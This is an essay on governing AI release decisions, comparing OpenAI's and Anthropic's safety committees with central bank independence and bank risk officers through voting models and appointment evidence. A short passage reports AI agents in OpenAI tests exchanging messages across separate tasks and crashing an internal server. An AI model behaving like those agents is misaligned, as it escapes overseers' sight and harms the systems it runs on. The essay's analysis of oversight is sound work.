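Investors and employees got the decision reversed anyway. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. The board agreed within five days to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only Adam D'Angelo, now a member of the safety committee, kept his seat.

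McCallum's objection concerns appointers who can formally reverse the decision. Here the people who reversed it had no such power, but the board could not run the company without them. Employees had much to lose, since many owned shares they expected to sell soon, and Microsoft's offer made it easier for them to carry out their threat to leave. A delegate may therefore also need protection from people who did not appoint her.

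The episode is only indirect evidence about halts. OpenAI later said an outside law firm had found that the dismissal was not due to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Dismissing a popular founder without much explanation is also a bigger shock to a company than delaying one model. Staff might accept a halt if they could see the test results, and some might resign if the company ignored it. To override a halt, somebody also has to release the model, in public and possibly in breach of a contract, whereas the directors in 2023 only had to back down.

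### Changing the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's safety committee now has some protection that the 2023 board lacked. Its approval right is part of the company's agreements with California and Delaware, so OpenAI can't abolish it just by rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. Notice is weaker than a veto, but it gives officials time to object and makes it much harder for OpenAI to make such changes quietly.

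This protects the committee better than it protects its members. The nonprofit's board could leave the approval right untouched and replace a strict member with a lenient one. The replacement might look like routine turnover, and the attorneys general might have little reason to object. The agreements would protect more if they treated removing a committee member during a disputed halt as a significant change.

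At Anthropic, the Trust that elects most of the directors sits between the shareholders and the board. *Institutions for Monetary Stability*, by the economists Christina and David Romer, proposes a similar structure for central banks, in which politicians choose a board of trustees, which chooses the policymakers. Politicians who wanted a different interest rate would have to change the trustees first. The extra step would slow them down, but it would also make it harder to remove a policymaker who is bad at the job.

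Anthropic's shareholders can skip that step. When the company described the Trust in 2023, it said a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It called this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement, and said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. This clause resembles Lohmann's override, and the difficulty of assembling the votes discourages its use. But the shareholders who hold those votes would also bear much of the loss from a long halt.

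A stock-market listing changes how hard it is to take the decision back. If the narrow majority of votes planned for Anthropic's seven co-founders also counted towards changing the Trust, the co-founders could block any change they disliked. They could not make a change alone, but if one required two thirds of the votes, for example, they would need only about a third of the remaining votes. The Trust's security would then depend mostly on the co-founders' continued support.

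Listing also makes some changes more visible. An American public company has to report a director's departure or a charter amendment within four business days, so outsiders would soon learn of an override made in either way. They might not learn of one made through an instruction to a committee or a private promise to one of its members. The directors would also see from the share price, within hours, how investors had reacted to a halt.

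## Choosing cautious people and giving them votes that count

Rules against overriding a delegate do not make her cautious, so appointers who want caution have to predict how a candidate will decide, usually before she has faced a decision of this kind. They also have to put her where her vote can change the outcome. The best evidence about prediction comes from central banks, where researchers can compare decades of votes with the lives of the people who cast them.

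### Careers, memories and reputations

Adolph (2013), *Central banker careers and inflation in industrial democracies*, found that central banks run by former private bankers deliver lower inflation than those run by former officials of other public agencies. An earlier version of the research, Adolph (2003), covered twenty rich democracies over half a century and found that central bankers' careers affected inflation about as much as the banks' legal independence did. In *The Missing Politics of Central Banks*, Adolph adds that former financiers bring higher unemployment in countries with weak labor movements, such as the United States and Britain, a drawback that Rogoff's model leaves out.

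Adolph thinks careers matter because people who have worked in finance learn to put a high value on low inflation, and because many of them hope to return to employers who want it. Caution that comes from hoping for a job lasts only as long as the next employer rewards it. A candidate for an AI developer's safety committee who expects to go back to a university may have less reason to please the company than one who expects to join or advise an AI firm. Alan Blinder has argued against this approach because he thinks responsible officials put their personal preferences aside and do their duty. Adolph's results suggest that many do not, or that they understand their duty differently.

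Personal memories also affect votes. In *The making of hawks and doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2021) estimated the inflation that each member of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee would expect if they had learned only from their own lifetime, with recent years counting most. The working paper, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017), covers 7,350 votes between 1951 and 2014. These experience-based forecasts typically differed by about 0.1 percentage points among members at the same meeting. A forecast higher by that amount raised a member's chance of dissenting in favor of tighter policy by almost a third, from about 4% to 5.2%, and lowered the chance of a dissent in favor of looser policy by about as much.

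Henry Wallich, who lived through Germany's hyperinflation as a child, served as a Federal Reserve governor from 1974 to 1986 and dissented 27 times, more than anyone else in the bank's history. One person's record is weak evidence, but it fits the general pattern.

Experience seems to work mainly by changing what people expect to happen, and less by changing how much they dislike inflation. When committee members wrote their own inflation forecasts, they gave their personal experience a weight of at least 37%, even though they had the staff's forecasts. Evidence can reduce caution that comes from a belief, but it only partly changed the beliefs of these well-informed experts.

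The pattern also holds outside the United States. For *The life experience of central bankers and monetary policy decisions*, Madeira (2025) collected biographies from more than 200 countries. In a later summary of the results, Madeira (2026) reports that when the chair's experience-based inflation forecast is one percentage point higher, the bank's interest rate is about 0.3 points higher. The effect is weaker in advanced economies.

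Living through a disaster does not necessarily make people more careful. This matters because nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so appointers might look for someone who has experienced a different kind of disaster. Madeira found that central bankers who had experienced natural disasters expressed less concern about climate change in their speeches, and that their banks were slower to join an international network on climate risk. People who have survived one disaster may feel they could cope with another.

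A reputation combines many such clues. *In Fed Watchers' Eyes* (Istrefi, 2019) used newspaper coverage to classify 130 members of the Federal Reserve's committee between 1960 and 2015 as hawks, who give priority to fighting inflation, or doves, who give more weight to growth and jobs. *Perceived FOMC* (Bordo and Istrefi, 2018) reports that 39% were consistently hawks, 30% were consistently doves, 24% changed sides and 7% never acquired a clear label. The labels matched the interest rates members had argued for in private, which the public learned only years later.

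These reputations drew partly on what members said and did in office, so they are better evidence that people are consistent than that an appointer could have predicted their views. Background alone predicts much less. Members with doctorates from universities linked to the Chicago school of economics, which blamed inflation on loose monetary policy, were more likely to be hawks. But education, year of birth and the state of the economy together explained only 28% of the variation in the committee's balance of hawks and doves. Even Republican presidents, whose party supposedly prefers tighter policy, appointed slightly more doves than hawks.

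Appointers may learn less than they expect from a candidate's past votes. Only 7% of the votes in Bordo and Istrefi's sample were dissents, and about 40% of members never dissented. One study they cite estimated that under Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, members disagreed privately about 30% of the time, but only 7.5% of votes were dissents. An AI developer needs someone who will worry and vote accordingly. Expertise may help, because 60% of the members without economics training always voted with the majority, compared with 34% of the economists.

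### Measuring attitudes to risk

Appointers could also try to measure caution directly. Psychologists use questionnaires, which ask people how willing they are to take risks, and choice tasks, such as choosing between a sure sum of money and a lottery. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (2017), Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of both kinds, along with questions about how often they did risky things such as smoking. Six months later, 109 of them repeated the tests.

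The questionnaire results agreed only weakly with the choice task results. The questionnaire answers pointed to a general willingness to take risks, which was stable over the six months and related to people's real-life behavior. Results from the choice tasks agreed poorly even with one another, so a candidate may look cautious in one lottery and bold in the next.

Questionnaires are therefore the better measure for research, but in a job interview a candidate can guess which answers the appointers want. They also measure a general dislike of risk, which is different from a low halt cutoff. Appointers could learn more by giving candidates the evidence from a dozen past release decisions, without the outcomes, and asking for a probability of catastrophe and a decision in each case. A candidate who releases at 2% and halts at 3% has revealed a cutoff between the two. She could still pretend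 to be more cautious than she is, but she would have to do it consistently across all twelve cases.

### Candidates who feign caution

In *Inflation and Reputation* (1985), the economists David Backus and John Driffill showed that such a pretence can last well into a term of office. In their model, the public can't tell a government that would never create surprise inflation from one that just hasn't done so yet. The second kind keeps inflation low at first so that people go on expecting low inflation, then creates the surprise near the end of its term, when it has little left to gain from a good reputation.

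An AI developer's delegate could likewise halt several unimportant models and then approve the one that matters. Suppose outsiders think a new delegate is equally likely to be strict or lenient, and that a strict one would certainly halt a particular model. If the model is minor, a lenient delegate might also halt it nine times out of ten to appear strict, so outsiders who see the halt should raise their estimate that she is strict only from 50% to 53%. If the halt would be so expensive that a lenient delegate would order it only one time in ten, their estimate should rise to 91%.

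People who really are strict have trouble proving it, because nobody can tell them from the impostors. Illing (1998), in *Gradualism vs Cold Turkey*, studied this problem just before the European Central Bank began work with no track record. In his model, a strict bank may be willing to cause deflation and a large loss of output at the start to show that it is strict. A strict safety delegate might similarly halt a system she considers safe enough, so that people believe her later. That halt would be a loss to society and wouldn't protect it.

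Appointers can reduce the need for such demonstrations by choosing someone who has already made sacrifices for the sake of caution, such as resigning over safety or publishing findings that damaged her career. Caution that a candidate expressed long before the post existed is also harder to fake than caution she first expressed while applying.

Some selection processes give candidates a reason to hide their caution instead. If executives have a say in the choice, a person who would halt at 2% may have a better chance of being chosen if they sound relaxed. Appointers who ask only whether a candidate seems reasonable could then appoint a stricter delegate than they intended.

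### People who change in office

A delegate who was sincere when appointed may also change her views later. Central bankers sometimes call this the Becket effect, after Thomas Becket. Henry II of England made Becket, his friend, archbishop of Canterbury in 1162, expecting a cooperative church, but Becket became its stubborn defender. A politician's ally may likewise become tough on inflation once she runs the central bank, because its staff, its legal purpose and her place in history give her reasons to keep prices stable.

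Bordo and Istrefi's record gives this idea only limited support. Some doves became hawks between 1969 and 1974, but inflation rose to 12% over those years, so they may have been responding to that. Another group turned hawkish in the 1990s, when many economists and politicians were calling for stable prices. In the late 1990s, several members moved the other way. Greenspan, once known as a hawk, argued that rising productivity allowed faster growth without inflation, and some other hawks on the committee came to agree with him. Members who changed sides had served a median of 10.8 years, compared with 6.7 for consistent hawks and 5.3 for consistent doves, but people who serve longer also have more time to change.

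At an AI developer, the same influences could make a delegate less cautious. Most of the people she meets there build models, believe in what they are doing and know more about the latest system than she does. She may come to like them, or to feel that her influence depends on not objecting too often.

A change of mind can also be correct. Greenspan is now widely thought to have been right about productivity, and the hawks he persuaded would have done harm by holding out. To help distinguish learning from capture, appointers could ask a new delegate to write down what evidence would lead her to accept more risk. If she later accepts more risk without that evidence, they should ask why.

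### The Christiano and Bernanke appointments

Two appointments in 2026 suggest what appointers at leading developers are looking for. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit, said it chose Christiano not only for his technical skill and his government work on testing AI models, but also because he "takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks". It called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said people ready to challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger.

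Caution was therefore part of the Foundation's stated reason, but mostly as a belief about danger and a willingness to disagree. The Foundation did not say that it wanted someone who would halt at a lower risk than its other directors would, and its announcement did not mention Christiano's published risk estimates of 4% over one year and 15% over three.

Christiano is unlikely to have feigned his concern, because he was writing about how people could lose control of AI years before OpenAI had a safety committee. His behavior in office is harder to predict, because having worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 may make him better at spotting weak arguments from its staff or more inclined to trust them. By the Foundation's account, he is a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his formal influence over releases comes from his seats at the nonprofit. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official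 to its board* instead reports that he joined the boards of both the nonprofit and the company.

On 9 July, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, according to Reuters. In Anthropic's announcement, the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, said Bernanke had led the Federal Reserve through the financial crisis with "expertise, independence, and sound judgment", and that this was the standard for trustees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said he would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies, but neither she nor Shah mentioned caution about catastrophe.

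The Trust seems to choose people mostly for their knowledge of a field. According to Anthropic, it appointed Richard Fontaine for his national security experience and, in January 2026, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for his background in law, governance and international affairs (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees consult the company when choosing new members. Bernanke now has one of their four votes.

Bernanke, the central banker at Anthropic, is not the kind Rogoff proposed, because Bordo and Istrefi class him as a dove, someone who worries more about unemployment than about inflation. We can infer almost nothing from that label about how he would judge an AI system. He spent much of his academic career studying the Great Depression, so he may well take rare disasters seriously. But his years at the Federal Reserve did not test how he would weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a large commercial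 gain.

His fame may matter more than his views. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) interprets the appointment as a bid for credibility, and notes that having someone so well known as a trustee makes it more damaging for the company to ignore the trustees. That would discourage the company from overriding them even if he were no more cautious than most people.

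### When one cautious member changes the outcome

Suppose a committee of five must approve each release. The members agree on the probability of catastrophe, but have halt cutoffs of 2, 5, 8, 10 and 12%. If approval needs a simple majority, the committee releases systems with a risk below 8%, because the members with cutoffs of 8, 10 and 12% all vote in favor. The member with the 8% cutoff is pivotal, meaning that their vote decides the outcome. If approval needs four votes, the committee's cutoff falls to 5%, and if approval needs all five, it falls to 2%.

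Appointers who want more caution might replace one member. The effect depends on whom they replace and on the voting rule.

| Change to the committee | Majority cutoff | Four-of-five cutoff | Unanimity cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 2% member replaced by a 1% member | 8% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% member replaced by a 1% member | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% member replaced by a 5% member | 5% | 5% | 2% |

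Replacing the member at 2% with someone even stricter makes no difference under majority rule, because that member would already vote against any system near the cutoff. Replacing the member at 10% moves the majority cutoff to 5%, whether the new member's own cutoff is 5% or 1%. A committee that votes by majority therefore needs enough moderately cautious people to make up a majority, and doesn't need extremists.

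It would be wise to have one more than that. In Bordo and Istrefi's sample, 24% of members changed sides during their service. If safety appointees were equally likely to change sides, independently of one another, the chance that at least one of five would change would be about 75%. A committee with four members at or below 5% would keep its majority cutoff at or below 5% even if one of them became lenient.

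OpenAI added Christiano to a committee of four without replacing anyone. Suppose the original four members had cutoffs of 5, 8, 10 and 12%, and the new member's is 2%. If a release needs majority approval, it needed three votes out of four before and needs three out of five now, so the committee's cutoff stays at 8%. If the company may go ahead unless a majority votes to stop it, the addition lowers the cutoff from 10% to 8%. The real cutoffs are unknown, and public documents don't make clear whether OpenAI needs an affirmative vote for each release.

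A member who is not pivotal can still persuade the others. If she finds a flaw in the safety tests that raises everyone's estimate from 6% to 9%, the original five-member committee halts by majority vote even though nobody's cutoff has changed. This may be the best reason to appoint technical experts, who can change the other members' estimates as well as vote.

The chair usually has more influence than a single vote would give. Bordo and Istrefi cite an estimate that the views of Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve for most of the 1970s, had about 40 to 50% of the weight in its decisions. Chairs control the agenda and can work towards a consensus before a vote. Malmendier and colleagues left chairs out of their analysis of dissents because no chair had dissented in more than sixty years. Appointers who have found only one cautious person may therefore do best to make her the chair.

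The Federal Reserve data also suggest that ordinary members influence decisions. Bordo and Istrefi's estimates imply that replacing one dove with one hawk was associated with an interest rate about 0.18 percentage points higher, given the same economic forecasts. If only the pivotal member's views affected the rate, most replacements would have had no effect.

### Requiring more than a majority

Two economists have argued that a committee can make a promise easier to keep even if its members are tempted to break it. Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Committees with Supermajority Voting Yield Commitment with Flexibility* (2006) that requiring more than a simple majority to change a policy can protect it from ordinary temptations while still letting the committee respond to large shocks. Alessandro Riboni found in *Committees as Substitutes for Commitment* (2010) that a committee can partly replace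 a binding promise when the existing policy stands unless members agree to change it. The Federal Reserve votes by simple majority, but Bordo and Istrefi cite research by Riboni and Francisco Ruge-Murcia in which a model requiring a larger majority fits its decisions better.

To see how this could work for halts, suppose a rival's approaching release triples the benefit that every member of the committee of five sees in going ahead. Their cutoffs rise to 6, 15, 24, 30 and 36%. Under majority rule, the committee now releases anything below 24%. That cutoff falls to 15% if a release needs four votes and to 6% if it needs all five. Only unanimity keeps the cutoff below 8%, the level at which the majority would have halted without the rival's release.

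A stricter rule can still allow a release when new evidence lowers the risk. If the developer has no rival, a committee that must approve releases unanimously halts a system with an estimated risk of 9%. If a test cuts the odds of catastrophe to a tenth of what they were, the risk falls to about 1% and all five members approve. If a weaker test cuts the odds only to a quarter, the risk is 2.4%, and the member whose limit is 2% blocks the release even though the other four consider the system clearly safe enough. Strong enough commercial pressure can also get a dangerous system approved, because the rule does not distinguish good reasons from equally strong bad ones.

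Requiring a larger majority makes it harder for the appointers to override the committee by replacing members. To release a system with a 9% risk, they would have to replace one of the original five members under majority rule, two if approval needs four votes, and three if it must be unanimous. For a system with a 3% risk, however, a unanimity rule leaves only one member opposed, and she faces all the pressure.

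All this assumes that the company needs the committee's approval to release the system. If the company may instead proceed unless enough members vote to stop it, requiring a larger majority has the opposite effect. The original committee would halt only above 10% if stopping a release took four votes, and only above 12% if it took all five. A company could therefore advertise a supermajority rule that sounds strict but makes halts less likely.

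A unanimity rule is also very sensitive to members' mistakes. Suppose each member objects to a safe system 10% of the time and approves a dangerous one 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| Votes needed for release | Safe systems blocked | Dangerous systems released |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.9% | 16.3% |
| Four of five | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| All five | 41.0% | 0.2% |

Raising the number of votes needed for a release from three to four prevents most of the dangerous releases and blocks relatively few safe systems. Going from four to five prevents few further dangerous releases but blocks about five times as many safe systems. These differences would be smaller in practice because members who read the same test results tend to make the same mistakes. Requiring a fifth vote could still be worthwhile if a catastrophe would be bad enough, but a company that loses two fifths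 of its safe releases will probably start looking for ways around the committee.

Members may also vote differently under a unanimity rule. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that requiring a unanimous verdict can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent person. A juror's vote to convict matters only if all the others also vote to convict, and she may take their votes as evidence that her own doubts are wrong. A safety committee member could reason the same way and approve a release she would have opposed on her own. Having members record their estimates and votes before learning anyone else's would at least show when this had happened.

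## Keeping cautious people informed, supported and in post

A committee member can hold the pivotal vote and still have little influence over a release. If the test results reach her the night before the vote, or she has nobody to help her interpret them, she will probably approve whatever management recommends. Management then gets its way without overruling or dismissing her.

### Formal and real authority

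Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior can always overrule her subordinate, and each may or may not find out what the possible projects are worth. If the superior finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, she accepts his proposal, because their interests partly coincide and choosing without that information could be much worse. He then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority.

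Let E be the chance that the superior learns the facts and e the chance that the subordinate does. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Here B is what her favorite project is worth to her, α is the fraction of that value she gets on average from his favorite, and g(E) is what she loses by investigating. If E is 20% and e is 90%, his favorite is chosen 72% of the time and hers 20%.

Suppose that 80% of the systems an AI developer's management wants to release carry a 1% chance of catastrophe and the other 20% carry an 11% chance, for an average of 3%. As before, the benefit of a release is 1 and the harm from a catastrophe is 20. A delegate who halts any system with a risk above 5% would stop the riskier systems if she could identify them. If she can't, every system looks like a 3% risk and she approves them all. Society then gains 0.40 per system on average, compared with 0.64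 if she knew which ones were dangerous.

A stricter delegate, with a cutoff of 2%, would make the same decisions as the first if both knew the facts. Without the facts, she would halt everything and society would gain nothing. Extra caution is therefore a poor substitute for information. But it does give management a reason to inform her, because she won't approve anything until she has seen evidence that it is safe. Appointers could create the same incentive without choosing a stricter delegate by requiring that whoever they appoint have the full test results for, say, three weeks before any release.

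This incentive works best for what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the recipient can check. An engineer's hunch that a model behaves differently during tests is softer. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate may tell his superior less if she has formal authority and her aims differ enough from his, because he fears what she will do with the information. If their aims are close, her authority can make him tell her more. An engineer who wants a model released might mention a vague worry to a less cautious delegate but keep it from one known to halt at 2%. Appointers who choose a delegate far more cautious than the staff should expect her to hear fewer informal warnings.

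A superior who is overloaded or short of time also has less real authority. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp them. A part-time committee member faces this problem with every model if the company briefs her only when the model is ready for release.

Selective reporting can mislead the delegate even if everything she hears is true. Suppose a safe system always passes a certain test, a dangerous one passes half the time, and she starts with a 4% estimate that the system is dangerous. If the company runs the test three times and the system passes each time, she should lower her estimate to about 0.5%. But if the company ran the test ten times and reported only three passing runs, her estimate should fall only to about 3.8%, because a dangerous system would pass at least three of ten runs about 95%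 of the time. She therefore needs the right to see every run and, ideally, to agree on the tests before they start.

### Risk officers at banks

The closest corporate evidence comes from banks, many of which employ a chief risk officer to restrain colleagues who earn more by taking risks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) studied 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They combined six facts about each bank into an index of how strong and independent its risk function was. Four were about the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance,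 and whether that committee met more often than average.

Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 did better in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. They had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets, better share returns and smaller falls on their shares' worst days. An earlier version, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), used 74 banks and found that those with strong risk functions had held fewer private-label mortgage securities, the kind issued without government backing. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite research by Benjamin Keys and colleagues, which found that borrowers defaulted less often at mortgage lenders where the risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' pay.

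By 2008 every bank in the sample had a risk officer, up from 40% in 1994, so having one couldn't explain which banks did well. The officer's rank varied much more, and even in 2009 only 43.5% of the banks had a risk officer among their five best-paid executives. A bank can create the post to satisfy its supervisors and leave real authority with the traders. An AI developer could likewise set up a safety committee without giving it real authority.

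The main difficulty in interpreting these results is selection, since a cautious bank may both hire a strong risk officer and take fewer risks. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks over the following decade and did not catch up. If banks chose their controls to match their risks, these banks should have strengthened theirs the most. The finding instead suggests that banks have lasting cultures, which might explain both their controls and their losses.

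Ellul and Yerramilli therefore also compared each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010, as the larger central bank studies did with countries. A bank still tended to have smaller extreme losses in the year after its risk function was stronger. But a new chief executive might promote the risk officer and cut risks at the same time. After further statistical tests, they concluded that such changes could not explain the whole result, though they acknowledged that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

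Reporting lines may matter too. In 2012 Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid reported that American banks whose risk officer answered to the board had better share returns and returns on equity in the financial crisis than banks whose risk officer answered to the chief executive or somebody else. This could also be a selection effect, because a board that wants to hear from its risk officer is probably more careful in other ways.

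A bank's risk officer also has an easier case to make than an AI developer's delegate. The losses she prevents would fall largely on the bank's shareholders, whereas much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders. Executives may therefore listen to a risk officer for selfish reasons that would not lead them to accept a halt.

### Paul Moore at HBOS

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, until its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in late 2004. Moore brought a whistleblowing claim and settled it on terms that he said prevented him from speaking. In February 2009, months after HBOS had needed a rescue, he told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its culture discouraged challenge. He believed he had lost his job for saying so.

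HBOS disputed this. It had asked the accountancy firm KPMG to investigate, and KPMG had found no merit in Moore's allegations. He objected that KPMG was also the bank's auditor. Crosby, by then deputy chairman of Britain's financial regulator, also denied the allegations but resigned from that post within days.

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards investigated the bank's failure and concluded in 2013 that the central risk function had low status compared with the lending divisions. Successive group risk directors lacked experience of risk work and knew that their chances of promotion were elsewhere in the bank.

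Moore's story is weaker evidence about the collapse than it may seem, because he worked in regulatory compliance and his warnings mostly concerned retail sales, while the bank's largest losses came from corporate and overseas lending. The Commission's finding about careers probably applies more widely, since hopes of a future job seem to influence central bankers too.

### Staff, budget and test results

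OpenAI's agreement with California requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". OpenAI has not published the contract that covers these resources, so the safety committee may have help that outsiders can't see.

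The committee's members also have other jobs. Christiano remains an adviser at the US government's AI testing center. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from all model evaluations there. His appointment may therefore have strengthened OpenAI's committee while somewhat weakening the government's own testing.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how a committee might miss a danger that management has not recognized. In May 2026 an OpenAI team noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not grasp the significance. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its tests. Not For Private Gain says it is unclear whether the committee heard about any of this. Management could not have warned the committee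 of a danger it had failed to recognize. A few engineers who worked for the committee and could read the raw logs might have recognized it, but the company's much larger staff did not.

#### Modeling safety teams on independent agencies

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) proposed giving AI companies' safety teams some of the protections that American law gives to bodies like the Federal Reserve. His example was OpenAI, where the Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided what to pass on to the company's leaders and the board. At the time, the chief executive appointed the group's members, who changed every year and had no protection from dismissal. The board therefore relied on people the chief executive had chosen for the facts it needed to oversee him.

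Under Caputo's proposal, the board would ratify appointments to both groups, and their members would be protected from removal and report directly to the board. Their funding would be separate and would not depend on the company's growth. These measures would make it harder for executives to filter test results before the results reached a committee like OpenAI's. They would probably do more than a small staff attached to the committee, because the protected employees would run the tests themselves.

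Caputo concedes that his plan would slow decisions and use resources that could otherwise bring people the benefits of AI. He also thinks outside regulation would still be needed. Engineers could also come to see a protected team as inspectors and stop inviting its members to meetings.

Protecting individual employees may not be enough, because a company can reorganize their work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness Team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A charter could protect the work too, for example by requiring the board's consent before the company cuts the testing budget or moves the testers under a different manager.

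The nonprofit could afford its own experts. Not For Private Gain puts the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion, so a staff costing $10 million a year would use 0.005% of it annually. A long halt would lower the value of that stake, but setting aside several years' funding in cash or government bonds would keep the staff's budget from depending on it. The main drawbacks of a separate staff are duplicated work and the risk that the committee hires people who know too little about the company's systems to ask good questions.

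#### Assessors and employees

Outside assessors could give a committee a second view of the evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organizations that study AI systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says their task is to independently evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The committee would benefit most if the assessors sent it their unedited findings at the same time as management.

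A committee also depends on employees who are willing to report problems. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote an open letter to its safety committee and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said they had followed the company's norms at the time and worried that colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI denies punishing them for speaking about safety and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

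Outsiders have little basis for choosing between these accounts. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Even if the dismissals were justified, employees who don't know what they may share are likely to share less. A company could adopt a written rule that any employee may take any safety concern, with the supporting documents, to the committee. Some of those concerns would be personal grievances, and more people would handle sensitive material, but the committee would no longer depend on a single channel.

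### Terms and pay

If five committee members serve one-year terms, whoever renews them can replace a majority within a year without dismissing anyone. If they serve five-year terms and one term ends each year, replacing a majority this way takes at least two years. A member who could not be reappointed would also worry less about her seat, because she would have no renewal to lose.

The drawback of long terms is that a company may be stuck for years with someone who has poor judgment or has fallen behind the technology. This is a bigger problem in AI than in central banking, because an expert's knowledge of the systems can go out of date within a year or two. Three-year terms might be a reasonable compromise, with training and staff to help members keep up.

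Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, provides some practical experience. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, two of its members, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), recommend that AI companies create bodies with irrevocable funding. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms, and the company could remove them only for cause. The bodies would publish their reasons and say clearly which of their decisions were binding, and the company would have to respond publicly even to non-binding advice.

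Yoshino and Lemos, who call Meta's Oversight Board a work in progress, report that it has issued more than 200 decisions, and that Meta must follow its instructions to remove or restore posts. The Board has also made more than 300 recommendations and counts about 75% of them as at least partly adopted. This record suggests that a company will accept frequent outside decisions when each one costs it little. It is weak evidence about whether an AI developer would comply with a halt, because restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a leading model could cost a developer a large part of a year's revenue.

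The two also criticize Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust for operating in near-total opacity. Its governing agreement is not public, and its trustees serve only one-year terms. The short terms are less of a threat than if the company renewed them, because the trustees elect one another. An executive who disliked a trustee would have to persuade the other trustees to drop her. But they could do so quietly when her term ended, and outsiders might not be able to tell this from an ordinary departure. Staggered three-year terms would make such a move more noticeable, and the trustees would still choose their own successors.

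Pay can also make a delegate less independent, even if she owns no shares. A member who lives mainly on her committee fee may fear losing it, and one who receives a token fee may depend on consulting for firms that want the company's business. A fixed salary for the whole term, payable even if the company removes her early, would address the fear of losing the fee, but the company would have to keep paying her even if it removed her for doing the job badly.

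The second problem calls for a ban on working for the developer, its investors or its main suppliers for some time after she leaves the post. This would put off some of the best-qualified candidates, since so many AI experts work for these companies or hope to. Appointers could partly offset this deterrent by continuing to pay her salary during the ban.

### Legal cover

Investors who lost money from a halt might sue the people who ordered it. A company can promise to pay a delegate's legal costs and any damages for decisions she made in good faith, and can buy insurance in case it cannot pay. The promise should continue after she leaves, because a lawsuit may come later. Too much protection could make her careless, so it should not cover dishonesty or a refusal to look at the evidence.

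The decision-maker also needs a lawyer who does not work for the company. OpenAI's agreements require directors who sit on both of its boards to take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's compliance officer and outside counsel give that training. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers.

### Public dissent

A right to publish dissent would let a delegate warn people outside the company when her colleagues won't listen, and would help outsiders judge her. Сизов noted in September that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents. Kolter may have pressed the company hard in private, but outsiders can't tell.

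Christiano's appointment started an argument about whether a researcher who joins such a board loses his public voice. In an online discussion, one critic wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave with less integrity. Another participant thought it sensible for some people to give up part of their public voice to influence powerful institutions, while others stayed outside and spoke freely. A third asked why anyone should have to choose. Some noted that Christiano now wrote more softly because he was a director, though one of them found his statement starker than his earlier writing.

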